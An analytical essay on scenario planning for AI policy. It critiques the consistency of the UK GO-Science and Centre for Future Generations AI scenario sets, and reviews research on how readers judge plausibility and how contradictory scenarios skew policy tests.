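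The purpose of the set also excuses some of its choices. Officials need a few memorable futures in which their plans fail in different ways. GO-Science wanted scenarios that were stretching and sometimes uncomfortable, and it says the real future will probably mix elements of all five. A scenario that goes against expert opinion can serve this purpose better than one that confirms it, if it explains how the events could happen. Unpredictable Advanced AI does this, and it led GO-Science to warn, sensibly, that laws may have to cover anyone who adapts or uses a powerful open model, as well as its original developer.

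Haste is a weaker excuse for leaving out the matrix, because if GO-Science tested every outcome against every other, as it says, it had already made the 40 judgements, and they would fit on one page. Departments across government have since used the scenarios. If GO-Science had published the judgements with a sentence of reasoning for each, departments could have checked which exclusions still made sense as open models improved, without waiting for new scenarios.

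## The Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises European policymakers, also used morphological analysis to build its AI scenarios, and it published much more of its working than GO-Science did. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, progress stalls. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after an accident. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, and in Take-off, AI systems take over their own development.

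### Nine yes-or-no parameters

The Centre began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. It kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other. It dropped others because they mainly influence those nine (public backlash, chip shortages) or mainly result from them (job losses). The published lists contain only 22 of the 25 parameters.

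| Parameter | True if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent misuse that kills over a million people, causes over $100 billion of damage or shifts election results by over 3% |
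| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | At least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP has public weights |
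| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a race for a decisive strategic advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts development above some threshold |

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Most of the parameters are defined concretely enough to check against a story. They also separate questions that GO-Science had combined on one axis, such as whether one developer leads and whether powerful models are open.

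### Three grounds for discarding combinations

The Centre looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and discarded combinations that were "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", often for more than one of these reasons. It chose the method partly because of Johansen's work for Norway, which does not allow combinations to be excluded as irrelevant.

Mixing the three grounds for leaving out scenarios (inconsistency, implausibility and irrelevance) makes a scenario set hard to update. An inconsistent combination can be left out permanently, but an implausible one should be added back if the evidence changes. Irrelevance depends on what the user wants to know. For example, a government considering a ban on open-weight models needs to see futures in which such models do little harm, but the Centre left these out because it found misuse more relevant to policy.

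The Centre lists four exclusions:

| Combination, as coded | Reason given | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| No scalable alignment, no automated R&D | Alignment matters less if AI systems stay less capable | Irrelevant |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | They can't all be true | Inconsistent |
| Powerful open-weight models, guardrails fail | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | Irrelevant |
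| Escalating rivalry, no automated R&D | Governments wouldn't race without rapid gains in research | Implausible |

The Centre doesn't report how many combinations remain, but the count follows from the codes. No parameter appears in more than one of these groups, so the numbers multiply:

- Useful agents appear in no exclusion, so both values remain.
- Open-weight models and guardrails keep 3 of their 4 combinations.
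- Front-runner, US lead and agreement keep 7 of 8.
- Alignment, automated R&D and rivalry keep 5 of 8.

The total is 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210, or 41% of the original 512.

### Codes that don't match the reasons

The Centre appears to have miscoded its exclusion of open-weight models. It says that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. In its coding, that should mean excluding the combination in which guardrails hold, but it excludes the one in which they fail. Read literally, this removes the futures that the Centre wanted to keep.

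Reversing the code would still leave 210 combinations, but it would not fully solve the problem. The guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, while the misuse in question comes from open models. In the ending called Decentralised Mayhem, criminals use an open model after a research collective removes its safeguards, which could happen even if the guardrails on closed models held. A parameter for whether large-scale misuse happens would express the intended exclusion better.

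The alignment exclusion has a similar problem. The Centre discards futures that have neither automated R&D nor solved alignment, so every remaining future without automated R&D has a method for aligning superhuman systems. If alignment matters little without automated R&D, it would make more sense to treat solved and unsolved alignment as one case. Neither of the published Plateau and Big AI scenarios mentions a solution to alignment. Research in Big AI is only 50% faster by early 2026, well short of threefold, and later gains remain partial. The two scenarios' four endings therefore seem to belong to a combination that the Centre discarded.

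The rivalry exclusion is a judgement about how governments behave, and the Centre's Arms Race story weakens it. In that story, the American president starts a secret joint project with the leading laboratories in 2026, after a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software but before AI agents dramatically accelerate research. Governments can evidently start racing because they expect automated research, and they could be wrong. A future in which two governments spend heavily on a race and the breakthrough never comes would be useful for testing a budget. Dropping this exclusion would add 42 combinations.

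### Who can be the front-runner

The Centre also defines a narrow American lead in two ways. In the list of parameters, it means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. In the explanation of the exclusion, it means that the United States is at least a year ahead.

The exclusion makes sense only under the first definition. An American front-runner is by definition at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer. Under the second definition, the two parameters would support each other, so there would be no reason to discard them. Ritchey expects pairwise checks to expose unclear concepts like this one.

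With the first definition, the result depends on who is in front:

- **An American developer.** The combination is impossible by definition, because the lead over China can't be both under a year and at least a year. An international agreement makes no difference.
- **A Chinese developer.** The leading American developer is behind, so it is certainly less than a year ahead. The definitions permit this.
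- **A developer from elsewhere, or an international consortium.** It could be a year ahead of everyone while the best American developer is slightly ahead of the best Chinese one. The definitions permit this too.

The possibility of a consortium may explain why the Centre applies the exclusion only when there is no multilateral agreement. Its definition of an agreement allows "designated international companies" to develop models that others may not, and one of these companies could become the front-runner. But limiting the exclusion in this way also leaves 30 combinations in which both parameters are true and there is an agreement, and none of them can have an American front-runner.

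If "narrow US lead" is read to mean that the United States is ahead, the parameter would be false both when a Chinese developer leads and when an American company leads by two years. Replacing the two parameters with one that names the leader and the size of its lead would distinguish the two cases.

None of the published stories has a Chinese front-runner. China comes closest in Arms Race, where it steals American model weights and catches up in June 2027. The Centre justifies the exclusion by saying that companies currently lead AI development, but that doesn't rule out a Chinese company getting a year ahead.

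### Two pairs that the list leaves open

The list of exclusions omits two pairs that look doubtful: a clear front-runner with powerful open-weight models, and powerful open-weight models with a multilateral agreement. Excluding the first pair would reduce the 210 combinations to 180, excluding the second would leave 170, and excluding both would leave 160.

The Centre notes that powerful open-weight models limit how far one developer can get ahead. But it defines "powerful" by a fixed amount of training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP. It estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the slowest growth rate in its appendix, 2.5-fold a year, the largest run passes 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. By the end of 2027, the leading companies in the Big AI scenario are heading for runs above 10²⁸ FLOP. An open-weight model trained with slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP could be well over a year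 behind by then, so its existence doesn't rule out a front-runner.

The pair is contradictory only if a competitor's open model is within a year of the leader's best, because the leader then isn't a front-runner by the Centre's definition. Evidence on catch-up rates suggests that cheap copying makes a long lead harder to keep, but that is only a reason to ask the author for an explanation.

An agreement can also coexist with powerful open-weight models. The Centre does not specify the threshold above which an agreement restricts development, so it could be 10²⁸ FLOP. Powerful models could also be public before an agreement restricts them. In Diplomacy, the United States and China ban open-source models above 10²⁷ FLOP only in 2029, about four years after the largest training runs reach that size.

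This pair would be contradictory if the agreement took effect before anyone published such a model, set its threshold at or below 10²⁷, and stopped every developer in the world. The definition does not require that. If the agreement is meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, the scenario does need to explain what the agreement still controls. The Centre was right to keep both pairs.

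### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The four exclusions remove 302 combinations. Grouping then reduces the other 210 to about ten, and this step is much harder to follow. The Centre looked for important types of future and decided which were "must-have" scenarios. It merged variants when changing one parameter didn't alter the policy questions. It doesn't publish the groups' codes, and its one worked example, on competition between the United States and China, ends with "parameters = …" where the codes should be.

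The Centre then consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding anyone with direct ties to industry. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but the experts described how it might settle into a long standoff. The Centre made this a separate ending, Multipolar World. It also revised Take-off so that advanced AI spreads to more developers, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had released new open-weight models.

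These changes probably made the stories better, but the Centre doesn't describe a second consistency check. According to its background research, open-weight developers are less likely to stay near the frontier when progress is fast. But in the finished Take-off scenario, where progress is fastest, a Chinese open-source company called UnboundAI releases models that rival the American leader's. The reasons given in the story, including efficient algorithms, a partnership that multiplies UnboundAI's compute by five, and fear of American dominance, partly explain this departure from the research.

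The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains the full stories, which are detailed enough to code for compute intensity, number of developers and regulation. The table assumes that the EU's AI Act stays in force except in stories where it explicitly doesn't. Building a leading AI system takes a lot of compute in all ten endings, so their compute intensity differs only in how much compute it takes to copy one.

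| Scenario and ending | Cost of copying | Actor count | Regulatory regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | Cheap | A few or many | Rules on use, by default |
| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Cheap | A few | Rules on use |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | Costly | A few | Rules on use |
| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | Costly | A few | Rules on use, with some control of training |
| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | Costly, if licensing is to work | A few | Licensing, with a ceiling on capability |
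| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | Probably costly | A few | Rules on use |
| Arms Race: Hot War | Costly, except by theft | A few | Rules on use, by default |
| Arms Race: Multipolar World | Costly, possibly becoming cheap | A few | Rules on use |
| Take-off: The Cognitive Revolution | Cheap | A few | Rules on use, by default |
| Take-off: Loss of Control | Cheap | A few, until one AI system takes over | Rules on use, by default |

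No ending contains a pair that the consistency matrix ruled out, but the ten endings use only three or four of the 27 configurations. In about half of them, copying is costly, a few developers lead and the only rules are on use. The illustrative cross-impact scores made this configuration inconsistent by 3, because costly training favours licensing. The stories explain fairly well why licensing doesn't follow. In Big AI, company executives persuade the president to restrict open models instead of their own, and in Arms Race and Unstable Pause, the rival governments don't trust each other enough.

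One of the Centre's nine core parameters is whether there is a clear front-runner, yet no ending clearly has one. In Big AI, three American companies are neck and neck. In Take-off, UnboundAI answers the American leader's most advanced system within two months. The exception is the distant future in Loss of Control, where several AI systems merge into one that rules the world, but counting developers makes little sense by then.

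### Publication bans in Mayhem and Blackmail

In Decentralised Mayhem, the leading company trains a much more reliable agent in 2027. A competitor matches it within four months and publishes the weights. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may still train any model, so the ban is a rule on use.

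In the story, the ban can't remove the model that has already been published, but it could keep new open models below that level for a while. The leading run used more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the compute needed has to fall at least 50-fold before a developer can legally publish an equally capable model. At the threefold yearly improvement used in the Centre for Future Generations' background research, that takes about 3.6 years, until early 2031. At the median catch-up rate given earlier, 16-fold a year, it takes 1.4 years, and the ban starts to fail before the story ends in mid-2029. The ban is therefore compatible with the Centre's own assumptions, but not with the faster catch-up rate.

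Silicon Blackmail is harder to classify. The American president forbids cloud companies to host training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for open-weight models, and enforces this abroad by threatening tighter controls on chips. Closed developers need no permission to train at any scale, so this isn't compute licensing. But the ban does restrict training for open-weight developers, so it doesn't quite fit "rules on use" either, which assumes that nothing effectively stops anyone from training.

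A developer could also get around the order by training a closed model and publishing it later, or by using its own data centre. The scenario's account of market power would still be coherent if the order failed, because five companies already control the cloud services, operating systems and office software that a competitor would need to reach customers.

### Whether compute intensity varies

The Centre's appendix gives each scenario a growth rate for the largest training run and a factor by which growth slows every year. The last column shows the resulting growth for 2025 to 2028, assuming each year's growth rate is the previous year's multiplied by the slowing factor. It leaves out adjustments for particular events, such as a war.

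| Scenario | Initial yearly growth | Slowing factor | Total growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5-fold | 0.7 | 5-fold |
| Big AI | 3-fold | 0.8 | 21-fold |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | 0.85 | 42-fold |
| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | 0.875 | 50-fold |
| Take-off | 3.5-fold | 0.9 | 80-fold |

Initial growth rates range only from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold, all below the historical 4- to 5-fold that the Centre cites in its background research. The slowing factors produce most of the difference by 2028, when the largest run in Take-off uses about 17 times as much compute as the largest in Plateau.

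The Take-off story assumes that training compute grows more than fivefold a year and describes models trained with over 10²⁹ FLOP by 2028, but the rates in the appendix lead to about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Either the story or the appendix needs correcting, although the Centre says that comparisons between scenarios matter more than individual numbers.

These rates measure how much compute the leaders use, so they don't show how much a developer needs to lead or to copy the leaders. The Centre similarly warns that compute and capability don't always rise together. None of the 22 published parameters covers the compute that leading methods need. The closest are chip shortages and the supply of training data, and neither is among the nine core parameters.

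The five scenarios therefore vary only one half of compute intensity, which is how much compute it takes to copy a model. Small training runs don't set most of the records in any of them. Even in Plateau, where bigger runs bring disappointing gains, the small models are compressed versions of large ones.

The compute needed to copy a capability also depends on automated R&D, which is one of the parameters in the set. If algorithms improve threefold a year and automated R&D triples the speed of research, three years of progress would fit into one, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold (3³) a year. Real progress could be slower, since experiments need chips too, and the leaders could keep their methods secret. But if even part of this progress reaches other developers, automated R&D greatly reduces the compute they need to copy the leaders.

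That is a problem for Licensed Utopia, which combines automated R&D with effective licensing. A treaty signed in 2031 caps model capability, and its members review the cap every year and can raise it. Companies need a licence to develop advanced models, which requires standard alignment techniques and frequent audits, and even licensed companies may not exceed the cap. Better algorithms don't make a capability cap obsolete, as they would a limit in FLOP, but they do make it harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²³ four years later. About 60 of the chips assumed earlier could do that in three months.

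The story covers only the treaty's first year, so it can end before inspectors face this problem. An early warning comes when a country outside the treaty blackmails two researchers into revealing key algorithms. The members respond with tighter security and a pause on new licences. For the scenario to last, they would also have to keep those algorithms secret for years or control very small clusters. Multipolar World raises the same problem directly when people ask whether better algorithms could allow dangerous training runs in small underground facilities.

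The scenarios cover only half of compute intensity, because large training runs lead the field in all five. This matters because the Centre has used the scenarios to choose policies. *AI Preparedness* narrows more than forty proposals to twenty that should work in all five scenarios. One of the most urgent is to build more computing infrastructure in Europe. The test couldn't show whether this investment would still be worthwhile if large training runs no longer led the field. It may well be sensible, since running models also takes chips.

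The published definitions and exclusions make this fairly easy to fix. The Centre could add a tenth parameter for whether most new records come from small training runs. This would double the 210 combinations to 420 before any new exclusions, and the Centre could then test its twenty proposals against at least one future in which most new records do come from small runs.

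## What contradictions do to a scenario's believability

The treaty in Licensed Utopia is easy to believe, partly because the story ends before better algorithms put much pressure on it. Readers can accept a scenario whose assumptions conflict and reject one whose assumptions are consistent, so believability is a poor substitute for a consistency check. It still matters, because people seldom act on scenarios they don't believe.

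### Consistent, plausible and probable

A scenario is consistent if its parts can all be true together, plausible if a reader accepts that it could happen, and probable if it is likely to happen. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from both consistency and probability, and call a scenario sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence that it could occur. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, which covers a technique that intelligence analysts use, treats plausibility and coherence as criteria that researchers can assess separately.

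The British scenarios show that a scenario can be consistent without being plausible. All five assume no new British policy on AI, and nothing in them contradicts that assumption, but GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

A scenario that combines several assumptions can be unlikely even when each assumption is more likely than not. If three independent assumptions each have a probability of 60%, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³ = 0.216, or about 22%. Adding four more independent details, each 90% likely, lowers it to about 14%.

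Assumptions in a scenario are seldom independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. It can be zero even if every pair of assumptions is possible. Imagine 100 possible futures:

- A and B hold without C in 30 of them.
- A and C hold without B in another 30.
- B and C hold without A in another 30.
- None of the three holds in the last 10.

Each assumption holds in 60 futures and each pair in 30, but no future contains all three. Someone who checks the assumptions one at a time, or even in pairs, would therefore find no contradiction. The scenario that combines cheap copying, a few developers and a licence meant to contain today's capabilities has this kind of contradiction.

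Low probabilities are normal in a scenario set. The revised matrix allows 19 configurations, so if one of them must occur, their average probability is only about 5%.

### Why added detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed description more probable than one part of it. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice at university. The students were then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

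In another experiment, much closer to scenario work, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The effect was smaller for a question about oil, where forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same drop combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

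The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, so the longer story was easier to imagine even though it was less probable. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could compare the two and notice the problem.

An explanation added to repair a scenario shows that its assumptions can coexist, but readers may wrongly take it as a sign that they probably will. Unpredictable Advanced AI, for example, needs its four-step account of how open-source developers get ahead. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of 24%. The outcome itself may be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to it.

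People are less likely to rate a combination of conditions as more probable than one of them alone when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When students were asked instead for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did so. Scenario groups could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures one assumption holds, and in how many of those the next one also holds.

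### What people mean by "plausible"

Scenario planners often ask for plausible futures instead of probable ones, hoping people will think beyond recent experience. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether this works. They recruited 264 adults with degrees through an online platform and gave them diagrams of the causes behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Participants saw the figures for August 2021, then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. One group was asked for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "probable" values.

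The table shows the average distance between the high and low values, taking the simple and complex versions of the diagrams together.

| Word in the question | House prices | Monthly COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |

"Surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable". The ranges for those two words differed significantly only for house prices, and that difference was small. A few enormous estimates inflated the figure of 25,000 deaths, so house prices are the better guide to the size of the effect. Derbyshire and colleagues also found that diagrams with more causes and links didn't lead to wider ranges.

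A questionnaire at the end suggests that the two words still differ somewhat in meaning. Among participants who had given plausible values, ratings for causal coherence, a compelling story and the absence of obstacles tended to rise and fall together, separately from ratings for likelihood. So coherence seems to be part of what people understand by "plausible". The experiment didn't test whether they would spot incoherence in a scenario.

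The way a scenario is presented may also affect how believable it seems. *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) draws on philosophy, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tests key hypotheses about plausibility in an experiment. It maps the features that indicate plausibility and explains how assessments vary between scenario methods. The same assumptions could therefore seem more convincing as a story than as a row in a table, or the reverse.

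In a study by Wertgen, Richter and Rouet, participants read short stories in which an expert or a non-expert made a claim. The more a claim conflicted with what readers already knew, the longer they took to read it and the less plausible they rated it. When a claim was only somewhat implausible, a credible speaker made it easier to accept. *Mere Plausibility Enhances Comprehension* (Abendroth and Richter, 2021) similarly describes readers as relying on quick checks against their existing beliefs.

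These experiments concern texts that conflict with what the reader already knows. But two assumptions can contradict each other even when each agrees with the reader's beliefs. To notice the contradiction, the reader has to remember the first assumption and work out what it implies for the second. In a scenario, the reader also has to do this inside an imagined world. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls this "plausibility squared" and argues that it makes it even harder to say what plausibility means. For example, most people have no experience to help them judge whether inspectors could find a 300-chip training run in 2030. Readers may also give a scenario the benefit of the doubt if it comes from a government department, as Wertgen's readers did with experts.

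### The public's view of the British scenarios

GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the five AI 2030 scenarios with 32 members of the public, first in an in-person workshop and then in an online one. Facilitators summarised the scenarios and explained that they left out new regulation and deliberately focused on risks. The facilitators then asked participants about the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each.

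| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | Reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible | Some felt that it was already starting to happen |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash | They expected AI to cost jobs, though a few saw only teething problems |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible | It could happen if the government regulates badly |
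| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed views, with some finding it quite plausible | AI seemed to be developing fast |
| AI Disappoints | Divided | Earlier hypes had come to nothing, but society would keep pushing for the next big thing |

Most of these reasons compare the scenario with current events or past experience, and none of them is about whether its assumptions fit together. Participants found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, even though its mix of high capability and open access contradicted the experts' judgement.

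GO-Science reports one objection that comes close to pointing out a contradiction. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, participants were confused about how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. This is a good question, but growth and mass unemployment aren't necessarily incompatible. Exports, investment and spending by the owners of AI systems could all support growth for a while, and the author should say which of these does so. Participants still regarded the scenario as inevitable, so noticing the tension apparently didn't make them believe it less. However, the summary of the discussions doesn't separate the people who raised the question from those who called the scenario inevitable.

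The format also made some contradictions hard to see. For the workshops, GO-Science replaced its axis for ownership and access with a factor called "constraints", which covered both strict regulation and limited access to data and powerful computers. People who treat regulation and compute as one factor are unlikely to ask whether a given regulation could work at a given level of compute. Participants liked AI Disappoints partly because they thought it had high constraints, even though it contains no new British rules and its constraints are on data, money and technology.

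The workshops involved only 32 people in group discussions, so they can't show how common any of these views is. GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and faster than ideal.

### When consistency matters to the people involved

Two German-funded projects combined cross-impact balances with computer simulation. One prepared assumptions for environmental models of Germany in 2030, and the other developed scenarios of water management in Lima, Peru, up to 2040. Interviews with 32 participants and outsiders show how much consistency mattered to them.

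The interviewees could generally tell what the scenarios assumed, but people who had no training in the method, or who had not taken part in that stage of the work, found it much harder to follow why the assumptions went together. This makes it harder for them to detect contradictions. If they can see that a scenario combines rapid population growth with a stable water supply, but not how one is supposed to affect the other, they can't easily judge whether the combination makes sense.

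Most interviewees also gave little weight to the scenarios' consistency or to their traceability, meaning how easily people can follow the way a scenario came about. In Lima, the group even gave up the consistent structure of one of its four scenarios near the end to keep everyone's support for the set. That may have been sensible, because a set that its users reject is of little use. But it shows that the people who commission and write scenarios may value other qualities more than consistency.

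### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that readers notice contradictions between a scenario's assumptions is weak. There is good evidence that readers react to claims that conflict with what they know, and in one example from the British workshops, participants questioned how two parts of a scenario fit together. The claim that a contradiction makes readers reject a scenario rests mostly on scenario researchers saying that it should. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, sees an urgent need for evidence that foresight tools work at all, and suggests experiments as one way to get it.

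A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write one version of a scenario in which a fixed licensing threshold keeps a dangerous capability scarce for ten years although copying is cheap, and a second in which the regulator lowers the threshold every year and finds the smaller training runs. Separate groups of readers would rate each version's plausibility and then say whether anything in it didn't fit. Because the second version is more detailed, and detail alone can persuade, a third group should read the contradictory version with an irrelevant detail as long as the repair. If the second and third versions got similar ratings, the repair would have added nothing to the scenario's believability beyond the effect of the extra detail.

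The test should also include specialists, since a regulator who has worked with compute thresholds knows what the first assumption implies for the second. However, the example of the forecasters in Istanbul suggests that expertise may not be enough.

### How a contradiction damages a scenario set

A contradiction can do harm even if no reader notices it, most simply by wasting a place in the set of scenarios. Planners rarely use more than about five, so an impossible one takes up about a fifth of their attention, and it may displace the only scenario in which small training runs set the records.

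The greater danger is that testing policies against an impossible scenario gives misleading results. Suppose a government is considering whether to spend £1 billion on defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The defences would prevent £2 billion of damage if dangerous models spread, and none if they don't. Officials test the plan in five equally weighted scenarios. Dangerous models spread in two of them but not in the other three, which include the scenario with the fixed threshold and cheap copying.

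| What officials do with the contradictory scenario | Scenarios where models spread | Average damage prevented | Result for a £1 billion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as written | 2 of 5 | £0.8 billion | Reject |
| Remove it | 2 of 4 | £1 billion | Break even |
| Correct it, so that followers copy the models | 3 of 5 | £1.2 billion | Accept |

In the contradictory scenario, the licence does what the defences are meant to do, so spending money on them looks wasteful. The same contradiction would make the licence look better than it is.

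Many planners look for policies that work in every scenario, as the Centre for Future Generations did with its twenty proposals, rather than averaging results. Under that rule, a single impossible scenario can lead them to reject a policy that would succeed in every possible one. If the policy succeeds in the impossible scenario too, the verdict doesn't change, but that scenario has taken the place of a possible one that might have exposed a weakness.

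A scenario that contains a contradiction can still test a policy if the policy's success doesn't depend on the assumptions that conflict. For example, the scenario with the fixed threshold could be useful for testing a retraining programme, as long as the number of jobs lost doesn't depend on who can copy a model.

The stress test that GO-Science recommends could catch some of these errors. Officials judge whether people in 2030 would consider the policy a success or a failure in each scenario, and explain why. Officials who explain why a licence succeeded are more likely to ask how inspectors found the smaller training runs than officials who only score it.

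### The case for keeping a jarring scenario

Removing every scenario that seems contradictory also has a drawback, because the belief that two things can't go together may be wrong, as it was for the energy forecasters who tied growth to energy use. In the AI example, the pairing of cheap copying with a lasting leader turned out to be strained but possible. If an analyst had deleted the scenarios containing that pairing without saying so, nobody would have had a reason to re-examine it.

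The experiment with house prices and COVID-19 deaths supports this argument. People asked for plausible values stayed fairly close to what they would have called probable, while those asked for surprising values strayed much further from it. A group that accepts only scenarios its members find plausible will probably end up with futures much like the ones it already expected.

But the argument supports keeping only some contradictions. Readers can't learn anything about the world from a scenario that breaks its own definitions. If the conflict is empirical, the scenario may be worth keeping, as long as the author states the belief it challenges and describes what would have to change for the assumptions to all be true at once. Without that explanation, readers have nothing to reconsider and may not even notice the contradiction.

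Planners can also leave a surprising development out of the main scenarios and introduce it as a shock. GO-Science suggests asking what would happen if something people expect to continue stopped. One of its examples is the expectation that big technology companies will stay at or near the frontier and quickly catch up with anyone who overtakes them. Officials can drop that expectation from each scenario and work out what else would have to change. This lets them explore the surprising idea without basing a spending decision on a world that may be impossible.
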